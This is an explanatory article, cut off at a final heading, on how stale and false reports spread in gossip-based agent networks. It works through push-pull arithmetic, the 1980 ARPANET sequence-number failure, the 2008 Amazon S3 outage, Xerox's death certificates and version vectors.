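# Stale and False Information in Peer-to-Peer Agent Networks: Consistency Checks, Source Confirmation and the Limits of Eventual Consistency

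## How reports pass from agent to agent, and how they go wrong

A peer-to-peer agent network is a group of programs, servers, vehicles or AI systems that directly exchange reports about the state of the world, without a central controller. Each agent, or peer, observes a small part of the world and gets the rest from other agents' reports. Such a network has no single point of failure and grows easily, but it has no central authority to check a report before it spreads or withdraw it afterwards.

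Suppose drones are searching a town after an earthquake. At nine o'clock one drone finds rubble across a road and sends its neighbours the report "road blocked". They relay it, and rescue vehicles on the far side of town plan their routes around the road. At ten a bulldozer clears the rubble. The drones keep relaying the report unchanged, but it is now stale, because it was once correct and no longer is. If the drone's software had instead mistaken a shadow for rubble, or if someone had taken control of the drone to keep the road empty, the report would be false, because it was never correct.

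Stale and false reports look identical to an agent at the far end of the chain. A newer observation can correct a stale report, provided that one exists and the receiver can tell it is newer. But a false report may well be the newest one any agent has, in which case comparing dates does not help. In *Revisiting Gossip Protocols*, Habiba and Khan (2025) propose letting AI agents share context by gossip. They describe rescue robots that pass on blocked roads and victim sightings this way, and warn that a stale or misleading report, such as a false safe zone, could be dangerous.

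### The gossip round

The obvious way for an agent to spread news is to send it to every other agent. Servers at Xerox did this in the 1980s to keep several hundred copies of a company directory consistent, and *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989) describes how it failed. Message queues overflowed, some machines were unreachable for long periods, and a sender's list of members could be out of date. A repair step that mailed the correct value to every site after a disagreement made things worse, because it could generate 90,000 messages in a night for data held on 300 servers.

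Their remedy was gossip, in which each agent repeatedly exchanges what it knows with a few randomly chosen peers. *Randomized Rumor Spreading*, by Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues, sets out the version that theorists usually analyse. Time is divided into rounds, and in each round every agent calls one other agent at random. The caller can send its report to the agent it called (a push), receive that agent's report (a pull), or do both in one call (push-pull). An agent that receives a report must wait until the next round to pass it on.

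Take 1,000 agents, one of which has a report, and let them push. After one round two agents have it. Both make a call in the second round, and almost certainly reach two agents who lack it, so now there are four. If *I* agents are informed, any given uninformed agent escapes all their calls with probability (1 − 1/999)^*I*. Multiplying that through, and treating each round's average as the next round's starting point, gives this run of informed agents from the start to round 17:

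1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 61, 117, 215, 367, 562, 751, 882, 951, 981, 993, 997, 999

For the first six or seven rounds the number nearly doubles each time, because there is hardly anyone to call who already knows. Perfect doubling would give 256 agents after eight rounds and 1,024 after ten. The actual averages are 215 and 562, since more and more calls go to agents that already have the report. Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, write the smooth version of this curve as

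d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(1 − *I*/*N*),

where *N* is the number of agents and β is the rate at which an informed agent passes the report on. The factor *I* drives the early growth. The factor in brackets is the share of agents still uninformed, and it chokes the growth off as that share goes to zero, which produces an S-shaped curve.

The total time has two parts. The number of informed agents first doubles each round, reaching nearly the whole population of *n* agents in about log₂ *n* rounds. Once nearly everyone is informed and pushing, each remaining agent still has about a 37% chance (1/e) of not being called in a given round, so the uninformed group shrinks by a factor of e per round and takes about ln *n* rounds to disappear. Demers and colleagues give the expected time for push as log₂ *n* + ln *n* plus a constant. The two logarithms add up to about 17 for 1,000 agents and about 34 for a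 million.

Pull works much better than push once most agents have the report. An uninformed agent that asks a random peer stays uninformed only if that peer lacks the report too. With 100 of the 1,000 agents still uninformed, one round of pull leaves about 10, and the next most likely leaves none. Push would reduce the 100 to 41, then 16, 6, 2 and 1. But pull is erratic at the start, because the one agent with the report has to wait for another to ask it, and each round there is again a 37% chance that none does. Karp and colleagues therefore combine push, which is predictable at the start, with pull, which is faster at the end.

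Even push-pull needs a number of rounds proportional to log *n*. Haeupler and Malkhi (2014), in *Optimal Gossip with Direct Addressing*, summarise the result that this is enough in the random-call model and that no method within the model can improve on that order. Push-pull does reduce traffic, because the average number of messages each agent sends grows only with log log *n*, which in practice hardly grows at all. Habiba and Khan cite a figure of 15 rounds for 25,000 agents that each contact three peers per round, which comes to under 20 seconds if a round lasts one second.

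### A wrong report and its correction

This arithmetic is the same for true and false reports. A false "road blocked" reaches 215 agents in eight rounds and 999 in seventeen, and Habiba and Khan write that gossip spreads incorrect information "with the same fervor as truth". Gossip is robust because it is redundant, so a few crashed relays barely slow a report down. For the same reason, a few careful agents that decline to pass on a false report barely slow it down either.

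A correction spreads by the same rule as the original report, but it starts later. Suppose the bulldozer finishes clearing the road in round 8 and one agent notices. Assume also that every agent recognises "road clear" as the newer report, drops the old one at once and pushes the new one from then on. The averages above then apply to both the old report and the correction.

| Round | Agents holding "blocked" | Agents holding "clear" |
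|---|---|---|
| 8 | 214 | 1 |
| 10 | 558 | 4 |
| 12 | 866 | 16 |
| 14 | 920 | 61 |
| 16 | 782 | 215 |
| 18 | 438 | 562 |
| 20 | 118 | 882 |
| 22 | 19 | 981 |

Six rounds after the road opened, 920 of the 1,000 agents hold a report that it is shut, far more than held it while the road was actually shut. The correction travels just as fast, but it starts with one relay when the old report already has 214, so for several rounds the old report reaches new agents faster than the correction can replace it. Push-pull would shorten the time this takes to resolve, but the correction would still start behind.

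The table also overstates how well the correction works, because it assumes that agents can always tell which report is newer. Demers and colleagues attach a timestamp to every value and keep the value with the larger timestamp. They hope that the clocks roughly agree with Greenwich Mean Time, and admit that if they do not, "the algorithms work formally but not practically". A drone whose clock runs two hours fast would stamp its nine o'clock observation as eleven, so any agent that received both reports would keep that observation and reject the ten o'clock correction.

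Agents also have to stop repeating old news at some point. In the scheme that Demers and colleagues call rumor mongering, an agent stops spreading a report after offering it to too many peers that already have it, so an update may never reach everyone. If the update is a correction, a few agents can keep the stale report indefinitely. The Xerox work also uses anti-entropy, in which pairs of agents compare their full contents and resolve every difference, to catch updates that rumor mongering misses. Anti-entropy is extremely reliable but uses too many resources to run often.

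A false report is even harder to correct than a stale one. When a closed road reopens, traffic starts to use it and somebody is likely to notice. No such event prompts a correction if the road was never shut, so some agent has to go and check it while every other agent is avoiding it.

### What eventual consistency promises

Designers usually call the behaviour of such systems eventual consistency, which guarantees that all copies of a piece of data will eventually agree if updates stop and messages keep arriving. All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2008), an article on the design of Amazon's storage services, gives a slightly stronger definition, in which every access eventually returns the last updated value if nobody makes new updates to the object. The best-known example is the Domain Name System, which turns internet names into addresses and spreads changes gradually through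 caches.

Demers and colleagues acknowledge that their sites can become fully consistent only when all updating has stopped, but add that at a reasonable rate of updates most of the information at any site is current anyway. That is acceptable for a company directory. In a town after an earthquake, however, updates keep coming, and the entries that change most are the ones rescuers need.

Eventual consistency also sets no deadline for an update to reach every agent. All Things Distributed uses the term "inconsistency window" for the time between an update and the point when every observer is sure to see it. An agent gets no signal that it is in this window. One can calculate the window's maximum length from communication delays, load and the number of copies, but only if no failures occur. If the network splits in two, each half may keep its own version for as long as the split lasts.

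Eventual consistency guarantees only that copies will come to agree, and they can agree on something false. The short essay *Safety and Liveness* (2012) gives the example of a system that answers 42 to every request, whatever anyone has written to it. Its copies always agree, so it is eventually consistent under the loose definition. The essay separates guarantees that something good will eventually happen (liveness) from guarantees that nothing bad will happen (safety), and classes eventual consistency as purely a liveness guarantee. The "last updated value" wording rules out the 42 system, and the essay acknowledges that real databases of this type do not return values that nobody wrote. But the last value written about the road may come from the drone that mistook a shadow for rubble, and a system that fully meets the guarantee will then bring all 1,000 agents to agree on a false report.

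### Faults that include lying

So far every agent has faithfully relayed what it received. A Byzantine fault is one in which an agent may do anything, including lie and tell different peers different things. The idea goes back to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, which showed that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty one, contrary to a common assumption. The name comes from a later paper by the same three, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), which imagines generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan by messenger, while traitors among them "may do anything they wish". A half-broken component that sends conflicting values to different parts of a system has the same effect, even without malice.

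Suppose agent A tells B that the road is open, and C then tells B, "A told me it was shut." Either C is lying, or A told B and C different things, which is called equivocation. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which happened. Lamport and colleagues prove that with ordinary messages, whose contents the sender can make up, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the participants are loyal, so tolerating one liar requires at least four agents. Unforgeable signed messages remove that limit. C would have to produce A's signature on "shut", and if A had signed both versions, the two signatures would prove the equivocation.

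"The Byzantine Generals Problem" requires that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent. These conditions don't ensure that the order is based on accurate information. If the commander is an honest drone with a faulty camera, both conditions are met when every honest agent adopts its mistake. The paper also aims to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but it doesn't try to formalise this goal because doing so would require defining a bad plan, which it considers hard.

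### Four questions for the receiver

An agent that receives "road blocked" can ask four things about it:

1. Who said this?
2. Is it newer than what I have?
3. Do others say so independently?
4. Is it true now?

A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, ties a report to a sender and shows that no relay has altered it. A signed report can still be wrong when it is sent, or go out of date afterwards.

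Timestamps, version numbers and version vectors (lists of counters, one for each agent that can make updates) help with the second, but they only compare a report with what the receiver already holds. In round 14 of the table, 920 agents could check their version of the road report against most of their peers and find nothing newer. Habiba and Khan suggest attaching an expiry time to each message. This limits how long an agent keeps using a report that nobody has refreshed, but someone has to guess in advance how long a road will stay blocked.

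The third question motivates proposals to accept a report only after several peers confirm it. Habiba and Khan mention requiring two sources as a possible rule for rescue robots. The difficulty is establishing that the peers confirmed the report independently. By round 8 of the example, 215 agents can repeat "road blocked", but all of them got it from one drone. Sources are independent only if their errors do not share a cause, and counting peers does not establish that. Even independent reports can be stale. If ten drones each saw the rubble at nine o'clock and the road was clear by ten, all ten reports were correct when made but are now false.

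Agents can settle the fourth question only by looking at the road again, and the answer starts to go out of date as soon as the drone flies on. They exchange reports because they cannot look at everything themselves, so in practice they use the first three questions as a substitute for the fourth. Each check that designers have built answers only some of the four.

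## ARPANET 1980 and Amazon S3 2008: corrupted status messages

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, became unusable for several hours. A faulty machine had dropped two bits from the sequence number of a status message, and the three resulting versions circulated endlessly through the network. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981), also circulated as the internet memo RFC 789, reconstructs the failure. It was written at Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company whose staff fixed the network.

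### How the ARPANET decided what was newer

The ARPANET's nodes were small computers called IMPs (Interface Message Processors), which forwarded data for the larger computers attached to them. To choose good routes, an IMP needed information about the whole network, but it could observe only its own lines. Each IMP therefore issued routing updates, which listed the neighbours it could reach and the average delay on each line. It had to issue at least one update a minute and could issue at most twelve a minute.

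These updates spread by flooding, which is more thorough than gossip. An IMP that accepted an update sent it to all its neighbours, including the one it came from. The returning copy served as an acknowledgement, and if none arrived within about 100 milliseconds, the sender resent the update. An update usually reached every IMP in about 100 milliseconds.

Each update carried a six-bit sequence number, from 0 to 63. The issuing IMP added one each time and went back to 0 after 63. Other IMPs kept only the latest update from each source, so they needed a rule for comparing two numbers on a scale that wraps around. Rosen gives it as follows. Update *n* is later than update *m* if either

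(a) *n* > *m* and *n* − *m* ≤ 32, or
(b) *n* < *m* and *m* − *n* > 32.

The 64 numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock face. The later of two numbers is the one up to half a turn ahead of the other, so 0 correctly counts as later than 63. The rule works as long as all the updates in circulation from one IMP lie within half a turn. That seemed a safe assumption, because half a turn is 32 updates, which take at least two minutes and forty seconds at a dozen a minute, and the old update should have been long gone by then.

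The designers also planned for IMPs losing contact with each other for so long that the sequence numbers might have wrapped around. If an IMP received no message with a later number from a source for one minute, it would accept the next message from that source, regardless of its number.

### Three updates in a circle

The first sign of trouble was that almost no IMP could communicate reliably with any other. Staff restarted several IMPs in their own building. Each worked until they reconnected it to the network, then failed like the rest. This suggested that something the neighbours were sending was causing the failures. Memory dumps then showed that nearly all the IMPs' buffers held routing updates waiting for processing. All of them came from IMP 50, which had been malfunctioning and was now off the network. Their sequence numbers repeated in the order 8, 40, 44.

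The comparison rule explains the order:

| Number the IMP holds | Number that arrives | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 40 − 8 = 32, which clause (a) just allows | 40 replaces 8 |
| 40 | 44 | 44 − 40 = 4, so clause (a) applies | 44 replaces 40 |
| 44 | 8 | 44 − 8 = 36, so clause (b) applies | 8 replaces 44 |

Each time an IMP accepted one of the three messages, it sent copies to all its neighbours, so the cycle continued. Processing these copies took most of the IMPs' computing time and memory. Too few buffers remained for the short HELLO messages that neighbouring IMPs used to test their lines, so the software declared working lines dead.

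None of the safeguards applied. The limit of a dozen updates a minute restricted only the IMP that issued them, and IMP 50 was not issuing any. The one-minute rule took effect only after a minute without updates, and the updates never stopped for that long.

The underlying weakness is that "later than" is not a proper ordering on a circle. If B is later than A and C is later than B, then C should be later than A, but when the numbers spread over more than half the circle, A can count as later than C instead. About one in four of the possible sets of three different numbers from the 64 form such a cycle. The design's safety depended on the assumption that three such numbers would never exist at once.

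Rosen's team first suspected that IMP 50's clock had been running ten or a hundred times too fast, which would have let it issue updates too quickly. Then they wrote the numbers in binary:

- 44 is 101100
- 40 is 101000
- 8 is 001000

Each line has one fewer 1 than the line above, and apart from these numbers the three updates were identical. Rosen concludes that only update 44 was real and that it had lost one bit and then another. He admits that the original could have been 8 with two bits added, but in his experience hardware drops bits much more often than it adds them. IMP 29, a direct neighbour of IMP 50, was dropping bits that day.

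### Why the checksum missed it

A checksum is a short value that a sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. The ARPANET's update packets had checksums, so the IMPs would have caught a bit lost in transmission between them.

But IMPs did not keep packets for resending. They copied each packet's contents into tables, which had no checksum, and built a new packet from the tables when they had to send it again. Most likely, one of the malfunctioning IMPs had to resend update 44 at least twice, and the update's stored number was corrupted in the meantime, first to 40 and then to 8.

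The simplest checksum shows why this goes unnoticed. The sender attaches one extra bit that records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The number 101100 has three 1s, so the extra bit means "odd". If the line changes the number to 101000, the receiver counts two 1s and detects the mismatch. But if the sender's memory loses the same bit before the sender counts the 1s, the sender attaches "even" and the receiver finds nothing wrong.

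Rosen defends not checking the tables at every access, because the checks would have used a lot of scarce computing time or memory to catch a type of fault that had occurred once in a year and a half. The hardware could detect single dropped bits in memory, but the operators had turned this feature off because most of its alarms were spurious and each one halted the machine until somebody visited it. These decisions were reasonable given how rarely a bit drops, but they look worse when one considers that bad memory at one node disabled nearly every node in the network.

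### Getting the network back

Working out a remedy took no more than an hour. IMP 50 was down anyway, so the operators could patch every other IMP to ignore its updates. Delivering the patch took several more hours because the IMPs were mostly unattended and the control centre could reach them only through the network that had failed.

According to Rosen, restarting every IMP simultaneously would have cleared the problem instantly, because no IMP would have had an old update to pass on. Restarting them one by one did not help, because each restarted IMP immediately picked up the bad updates from its neighbours.

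To prevent a repeat, Rosen's team planned to change "≤" to "<" in clause (a), so that 40 would no longer count as later than 8 and this cycle would break. Rosen warns that the change cannot rule out related problems, and another cycle is easy to construct. Suppose the true number is 35 (100011), one resent copy loses one bit and becomes 33 (100001), and another loses two bits and becomes 2 (000010). Under the amended rule, 35 is later than 33, 33 is later than 2, and 2 is later than 35.

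Rosen thought the network lacked an alarm that would detect any high-priority process using too much of a machine and automatically take that machine out of service. He considered the routing rule irrelevant, since the routes had been correct throughout.

### Perlman's repair

Radia Perlman wanted to use a similar routing method in DECnet, the network design of the computer maker Digital. She recalls in *Tutorial on Bridges, Routers, Switches, Oh My!* that her manager would allow it only if she could prove it was stable, and the ARPANET had just shown that it could be unstable. She published her fix in 1983. Varghese, in *10 Network Papers that Changed the World*, credits that paper with helping to make this kind of routing work.

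The 1983 version numbered its updates along a "lollipop", a straight run of numbers leading into a circle. Designers later simplified this to a linear sequence, in which the larger number is always newer. Perlman, Varghese and Lauck describe the linear version in detail in *Reliable broadcast of information in a wide area network*, a patent filed in 1989. With linear numbering, 44 counts as newer than both 40 and 8, so every IMP would have settled on 44 and the flood would have stopped.

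A linear sequence cannot wrap around, so it needs enough numbers not to run out. OSPF, a routing protocol that grew out of this work, uses 32-bit sequence numbers, according to *LS sequence number* in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia. At a dozen updates a minute, an IMP would have used up the ARPANET's 64 numbers in a little over five minutes, while 32-bit numbers would last about 680 years.

A long sequence number does not help by itself if corruption raises its value. Suppose a flipped bit turns update 44 into update two billion. Every other node then discards the source's genuine updates, 45 and 46, as older. Perlman's design deals with this in two ways. A node that receives an older update sends back the newer one it holds, whereas an ARPANET node would have ignored the old one. The source therefore receives the update numbered two billion under its own name and can give its next update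 a higher number.

If the source is down and cannot reply, routers rely on the age field, which holds an update's remaining lifetime. Every router reduces this value when the update arrives and keeps reducing it while storing the update, then deletes the update shortly after the value reaches zero. An age field would eventually have ended even the 8, 40, 44 cycle, because every relay would have shortened the lifetime of the copy it passed on.

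The same field lets a source withdraw everything it has issued, which it must do if it reaches the maximum sequence number. It sends a purging packet with that number and no remaining lifetime. Other routers accept the packet because of its number, keep it for about two minutes so that it can spread, and then delete it. The source can then start again from the lowest number.

These measures make the protocol self-stabilizing, meaning it returns to correct operation from any state, however corrupt, without anyone patching or restarting it. Perlman notes, however, that her design recovers "only after sick/evil node gone". While a faulty router stays connected, it can keep sending bad updates faster than the old ones expire.

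According to Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, she also added a checksum to the update itself, which detects corruption in a router's database as well as on the line.

All of this relies on each router issuing updates only about its own lines, so that a single counter can order them. When several agents can change the same entry, a single counter no longer works, and designers use version vectors instead.

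### What an age limit costs

If the drones' "road blocked" report had a lifetime of two hours, it would expire at eleven even if the correction never arrived. But the road reopened at ten, so drones that missed the correction would avoid it for another hour.

Behrens and Garcia-Luna-Aceves, in *Fast Dissemination of Link States Using Bounded Sequence Numbers* (1997), describe the drawbacks of age fields in routing. Updates need long lifetimes, about an hour in the protocols of the time, or routers lose valid ones. Since every update eventually expires, each source must keep reissuing its updates even when nothing has changed. And if part of the network loses contact with a source, that source's old updates stay there until they expire. They propose replacing the age field with a round of questions and replies, in which a node knows that old information is gone once all its neighbours have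 answered. This is quicker, but it requires the nodes to coordinate.

Age fields also depend on timers, though less heavily than timestamps do. A drone's clock can show the wrong hour, because a remaining lifetime doesn't depend on the time of day, but all the drones' clocks must run at the same speed. A drone whose timer runs at double speed deletes a two-hour report after an hour, and one whose timer sticks keeps the report indefinitely. Perlman and colleagues allow for ordinary differences in timer speed by having a source wait before it reuses low numbers. In the cautious version, the source waits for the maximum age, typically two hours, then sends the purging packet, and then waits for the two-minute purge time plus a margin for differences between clocks.

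A router whose timer runs fast can cause the whole network to delete a valid update. In this design, when two copies of an update have the same sequence number and one has expired, the router accepts the expired copy and forwards it. Purges need this rule to spread, but it also spreads the deletion when a router wrongly counts an update down to zero. The source then has to issue a replacement, which will be deleted too if the fault persists.

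Corruption can produce the same result, and checksums don't catch it. Decraene and Schmitz, in *IS-IS LSP lifetime corruption*, point out that in IS-IS, the routing protocol that Digital developed for DECnet, neither the checksum nor the cryptographic authentication covers the lifetime field. Every router along the way has to change an age field, which would invalidate any checksum or signature from the source that covered it. Wells, Decraene and colleagues (2016), in *IS-IS Minimum Remaining Lifetime*, warn that a corrupted lifetime can cause or worsen a storm of flooding, and that an attacker could exploit this deliberately. Thirty-six years after the ARPANET failure, engineers were still writing rules to stop one damaged field from flooding a network, in this case a field added for safety.

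### Amazon S3, 20 July 2008

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps customers' files on a very large number of servers. During the outage, Amazon told the technology writer Malik that S3's components need information about one another's state, for example to decide which of several storage servers should handle a request. They got this information by gossip. When one server contacted another to process a customer's request, the two exchanged the information they had about the state of the system before handling the request.

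Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) gives the company's own timeline for that Sunday, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:40 | Error rates start to climb in every S3 data centre |
| 8:50 | Very few requests succeed |
| 9:41 | Engineers trace the problem to communication between servers |
| 10:32 | They decide to stop all such communication and clear the system's state |
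| 11:05 | Communication has stopped and the state is clear |
| 14:20 | Servers can communicate again, and engineers begin to restart request processing |
| 15:10 | Service in Europe is back to normal |
| 16:58 | Service in the United States is back to normal |

The engineers first reduced the load on the system in several stages, which had no effect. They then found that many servers were spending almost all their time gossiping, and that an unusual number had failed while doing so. Customers' requests had to wait for the gossip to finish, so hardly any got through. Europe recovered first because it had fewer servers.

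The cause was a handful of messages that each had a single wrong bit. Other servers could still read these messages, so they passed on the incorrect information about the system's state. Amazon did not explain how this made the servers gossip so much. It later reduced gossip about failed servers, which suggests that false reports of failure contributed.

Amazon applied MD5, a common checksum method, to customers' files when it received, stored and retrieved them, but it did not apply a checksum to this internal state information. Miller (2008), in *Amazon S3 Issues*, reports that a single faulty load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers, had corrupted some customers' data over a weekend in June, a month earlier. That problem affected files with MD5 checks, and Data Center Knowledge quotes Amazon's promise to watch for unusual numbers of errors on requests that carried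 them. The messages corrupted in July had no checksum, so they produced no such errors.

Amazon shortened the time needed to restore system-wide state, reduced gossip about failed servers, added alarms for gossip rates and failures, and began adding checksums to state messages so that servers could log and reject corrupt ones. The alarms resemble what Rosen asked for in 1981.

### Correct software, bad input

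In both failures, the relaying software worked as its designers intended. IMPs accepted the update that their rule identified as later, and S3's servers passed on what they had received. Redundancy therefore gave no protection, because each extra copy was another place for the bad data to survive. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* compares the S3 outage to a backup process that takes over from a crashed one, inherits the same corrupted data and crashes as well.

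Both groups of operators therefore had to deal with every node. Amazon's engineers stopped all of their servers and wiped the state, which was slow but worked because servers can rediscover which others are running. A search team could also wipe its drones' memories, but it would lose the true reports along with the false ones and would have to fly over the town again to replace them.

Amazon's new checksums were a sensible precaution, but how much they would have helped on 20 July depends on where the bit flipped, which Amazon did not publish. A checksum can show only that a message has not changed since the checksum was computed, and not with complete certainty, because two different messages can occasionally share a checksum. If the bit flipped on the way between two servers, the receiver would have caught it, but if it flipped in a server's memory before the server computed the checksum,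 the message would have passed, as update 40 did in 1980.

A checksum also does not prove who sent a message, because anyone who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. A digital signature would prove who sent it, but a server with a bad memory chip could still put a valid signature on incorrect state.

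## Xerox's directory and Amazon's shopping cart: deleted entries that came back

When several agents keep copies of the same entry and can all change it, deleting it is hard. In Xerox's company directory, an entry that someone deleted at one server would come back from another that still had a copy. Twenty years later, Amazon's shopping carts had a similar fault, which Amazon's engineers knowingly accepted.

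Xerox's directory, the Clearinghouse, translated names into addresses. Oppen and Dalal (1981), in *The Clearinghouse*, give the example of Daisy@SDD@Xerox, a printer called Daisy in the domain SDD of the organisation Xerox. A computer with a file to print could look up this name to get the printer's network address. Other entries recorded which server held a user's mail, or listed the members of a mailing list. Some domains had a copy on all of the several hundred servers.

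### Comparing copies and passing on news

Each Clearinghouse server was supposed to run anti-entropy, a full comparison of its copy with another server's, once a night for each domain. The servers had from midnight to 6 a.m., but the network was so busy that many did not finish. Most of the work was also wasted, because the two copies were usually almost identical.

Demers and colleagues describe a more efficient method, in which the servers compare checksums of their copies and go through the full contents only if the checksums differ. A very recent update would make them differ, because some servers have it and others do not. The servers therefore exchange all updates younger than some limit before they compare checksums. The limit has to be longer than an update normally takes to reach every server. If the network grows so large that updates take longer than the limit to spread, most checksums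 differ and the servers have to compare their full contents.

Rumor mongering uses fewer resources, but it can miss some servers, and how many depends on how soon the others stop spreading an update. In the basic model, a server stops with probability 1/*k* each time it calls one that already has the update, so it makes an average of *k* wasted calls before stopping.

A short calculation gives the share of servers, *s*, that never get the update. Out of *n* servers, (1 − *s*)*n* do get it. Each of them accounts for one useful call, the one that informed it, and about *k* wasted calls of its own. That makes about (*k* + 1)(1 − *s*)*n* calls in total. Any given server escapes a single random call with probability 1 − 1/*n*, and escapes all of them with probability of about e^(−(*k*+1)(1−*s*)). This probability must equal the share that misses out, so

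*s* = e^(−(*k*+1)(1−*s*)).

Demers and colleagues get the same formula from differential equations. Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, prove that it holds for very large populations when each agent stops after exactly *k* wasted calls. The Xerox team also simulated that version with 1,000 servers:

| Wasted calls before stopping (*k*) | Share that misses the update, by the formula | Share in the simulation |
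|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 6% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 0.36% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.12% |

With *k* = 1, then, about 200 of the 1,000 drones in the earthquake example would never receive the update that the road had reopened. Letting each drone make one more wasted call before it stops cuts that share by roughly two-thirds. With pull, only about 0.06% of the simulated servers missed an update at *k* = 2.

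These figures assume that servers choose partners at random from the whole network. Random choice overloaded the few links between Europe and North America, so Xerox made servers prefer nearby partners for anti-entropy. In one set of simulations, this cut the comparisons crossing a link to Bushey in England from about 76 per cycle to 2.4. The time for an update to reach the last server rose from 7.8 cycles to 13.3, which seems worthwhile for such a large reduction in traffic.

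The same preference can make rumor mongering fail. Suppose two servers are close to each other and far from all the rest. If one receives an update and sends it to the other, they may then call only each other until they stop spreading it, and no other server will receive it. Anti-entropy has no such stopping point, so it would eventually pass the update on.

### Why an erased entry returned

Suppose Xerox scraps the printer Daisy, and an administrator erases its entry from server A but not from server B. When the two servers next compare copies, B has an entry for Daisy and A has none, as would also be the case if the entry were new and A had not yet received it. The servers therefore copy the entry back to A. Demers and colleagues call such entries "resurrected". The thoroughness of anti-entropy makes this worse, because one surviving copy anywhere is enough to restore all the others.

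Xerox's solution is to replace the deleted entry with a death certificate, which records when the entry was deleted. The certificate spreads like any other update and removes every older copy of the entry it reaches. Like other updates, it works only if the servers' clocks roughly agree.

Death certificates pile up, so servers eventually have to discard them. They could wait until every server has received the certificate, but in a network of several hundred, some server is quite likely to be down for hours or days at any given time. One that never comes back would prevent the certificate from being discarded until somebody formally removed that server from the network. Discarding certificates after a fixed time, such as 30 days, is much simpler. But then a server that has been disconnected for 31 days can return with its old entry for Daisy and, with no certificate left to cancel it, spread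 the entry across the network again.

Demers and colleagues reduce this risk with dormant death certificates. After an initial period, most servers delete the certificate, but a few randomly chosen ones keep a copy for much longer. If an old entry for Daisy reaches one of these servers, the server reactivates the certificate and sends it through the whole network again.

This saves a lot of storage. With 300 servers, keeping a certificate on every server for 30 days uses 9,000 server-days of storage. Keeping it on every server for only 15 days frees 4,500 server-days, enough for four servers to keep a dormant copy for another 1,125 days, or about three years. All four could fail permanently in that time, and the chance that they have is 1 in 16 by the time half of all servers have failed.

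Reactivating a certificate could delete a newer, valid entry. Suppose Xerox bought a new printer after the deletion and also called it Daisy. If a server reactivated the old certificate by stamping it with the current time, the certificate would count as newer than the new printer's entry and delete it. Each certificate therefore carries two timestamps. The original timestamp determines which entries it cancels, and an activation timestamp determines how long servers keep it and pass it on.

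With a fixed initial period, the scheme also works only up to a certain network size. The larger the network, the longer a certificate takes to reach every server. Once that takes longer than the initial period, after which most servers discard the certificate, old entries regularly encounter dormant certificates and reactivate them. Each reactivation adds traffic, which slows the spread of certificates and causes more reactivations. Demers and colleagues expect this to end in "catastrophic failure" unless the operators lengthen the initial period as the network grows.

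### Version vectors

Timestamps order any two versions, even when neither writer knew about the other. Suppose one administrator corrects Daisy's address while another, at a different server, updates Daisy's list of fonts. If the servers store the entry as a single value, the version with the later timestamp wins and the other change disappears. Oppen and Dalal anticipated this problem for mailing lists and made sets of names a separate data type, so that two people could add themselves to the same list at the same time.

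A more general answer appeared in *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (1983), by Parker, Popek and colleagues, who were designing a network operating system called LOCUS at the University of California, Los Angeles. Its users could keep editing their copies of a file while the network was split, so the system had to work out afterwards which copies conflicted. The paper appears to have introduced the term "version vector", according to *Who invented vector clocks?* (2023).

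The counters in a version vector, one for each agent that can change the entry, follow three rules:

1. **Increment.** An agent that changes the entry adds one to its own counter.
2. **Compare.** One version replaces another if none of its counters is lower and at least one is higher. If each version has a higher counter somewhere, the two are concurrent.
3. **Merge.** An agent that reconciles two concurrent versions takes the higher value of each counter and then adds one to its own.

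Suppose three drones, A, B and C, share an entry about a road:

| What happens | Vector (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| A sees rubble and writes "blocked" | 1, 0, 0 |
| B has A's version, sees the bulldozer finish and writes "clear" | 1, 1, 0 |
| C also has A's version, but not B's, and writes "blocked, casualty at north end" | 1, 0, 1 |
| A receives both new versions and writes "clear, casualty at north end" | 2, 1, 1 |

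B's version replaces A's first version because none of its counters is lower and its second counter is higher. The comparison doesn't use clocks, so the result would be the same if A's clock ran two hours fast.

B's and C's versions are concurrent. B's has the higher second counter and C's has the higher third one, so each contains a change the other lacks. Keeping only the version with the later timestamp would have lost either the cleared road or the casualty. The vectors only show that the versions conflict, and something that understands the reports has to combine them.

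A's final version replaces both. A takes the higher value of each counter, which gives 1, 1, 1, and then adds one to its own counter for the edit, which gives 2, 1, 1. If B reconciles the same two versions at the same time and decides that the road is still blocked, B's version gets 1, 2, 1, and the conflict is visible. If neither added one for its edit, the two different texts would both carry 1, 1, 1, and nobody could detect the disagreement.

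Parker and colleagues prove that the vectors conflict exactly when agents have changed a file independently and nobody has reconciled the results. A simple timestamp scheme also catches every real conflict but raises false alarms. Ramarao (1987), in *Comments on "Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems"*, objected that maintaining the vectors is impossible if the network can reconfigure arbitrarily after a split.

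Versions conflict because of how they came about, and their contents may well be identical. Parker and colleagues imagine an account with $20 million in it, which both halves of a split network reduce to zero. The copies agree, but if these were withdrawals then someone has taken out $40 million, and the vectors rightly conflict. In other cases the alarm is unnecessary. If drones B and C both change "blocked" to "clear", their versions conflict even though the entries match. The match is mildly reassuring, since neither drone had the other's new version when it wrote its own, but they could still have made the same mistake for the same reason.

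Version vectors can also miss a conflict that involves two entries. Parker and colleagues credit Mark Brown with an example, adapted here to the earthquake. Suppose ambulances need at least one of East Road and West Road. One drone reads that both are open and reserves East Road for bulldozers. Another drone, out of contact with the first, reads the same and reserves West Road. Each entry has changed only once, so neither vector shows a conflict, but the ambulances have no road left.

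### Amazon's shopping cart

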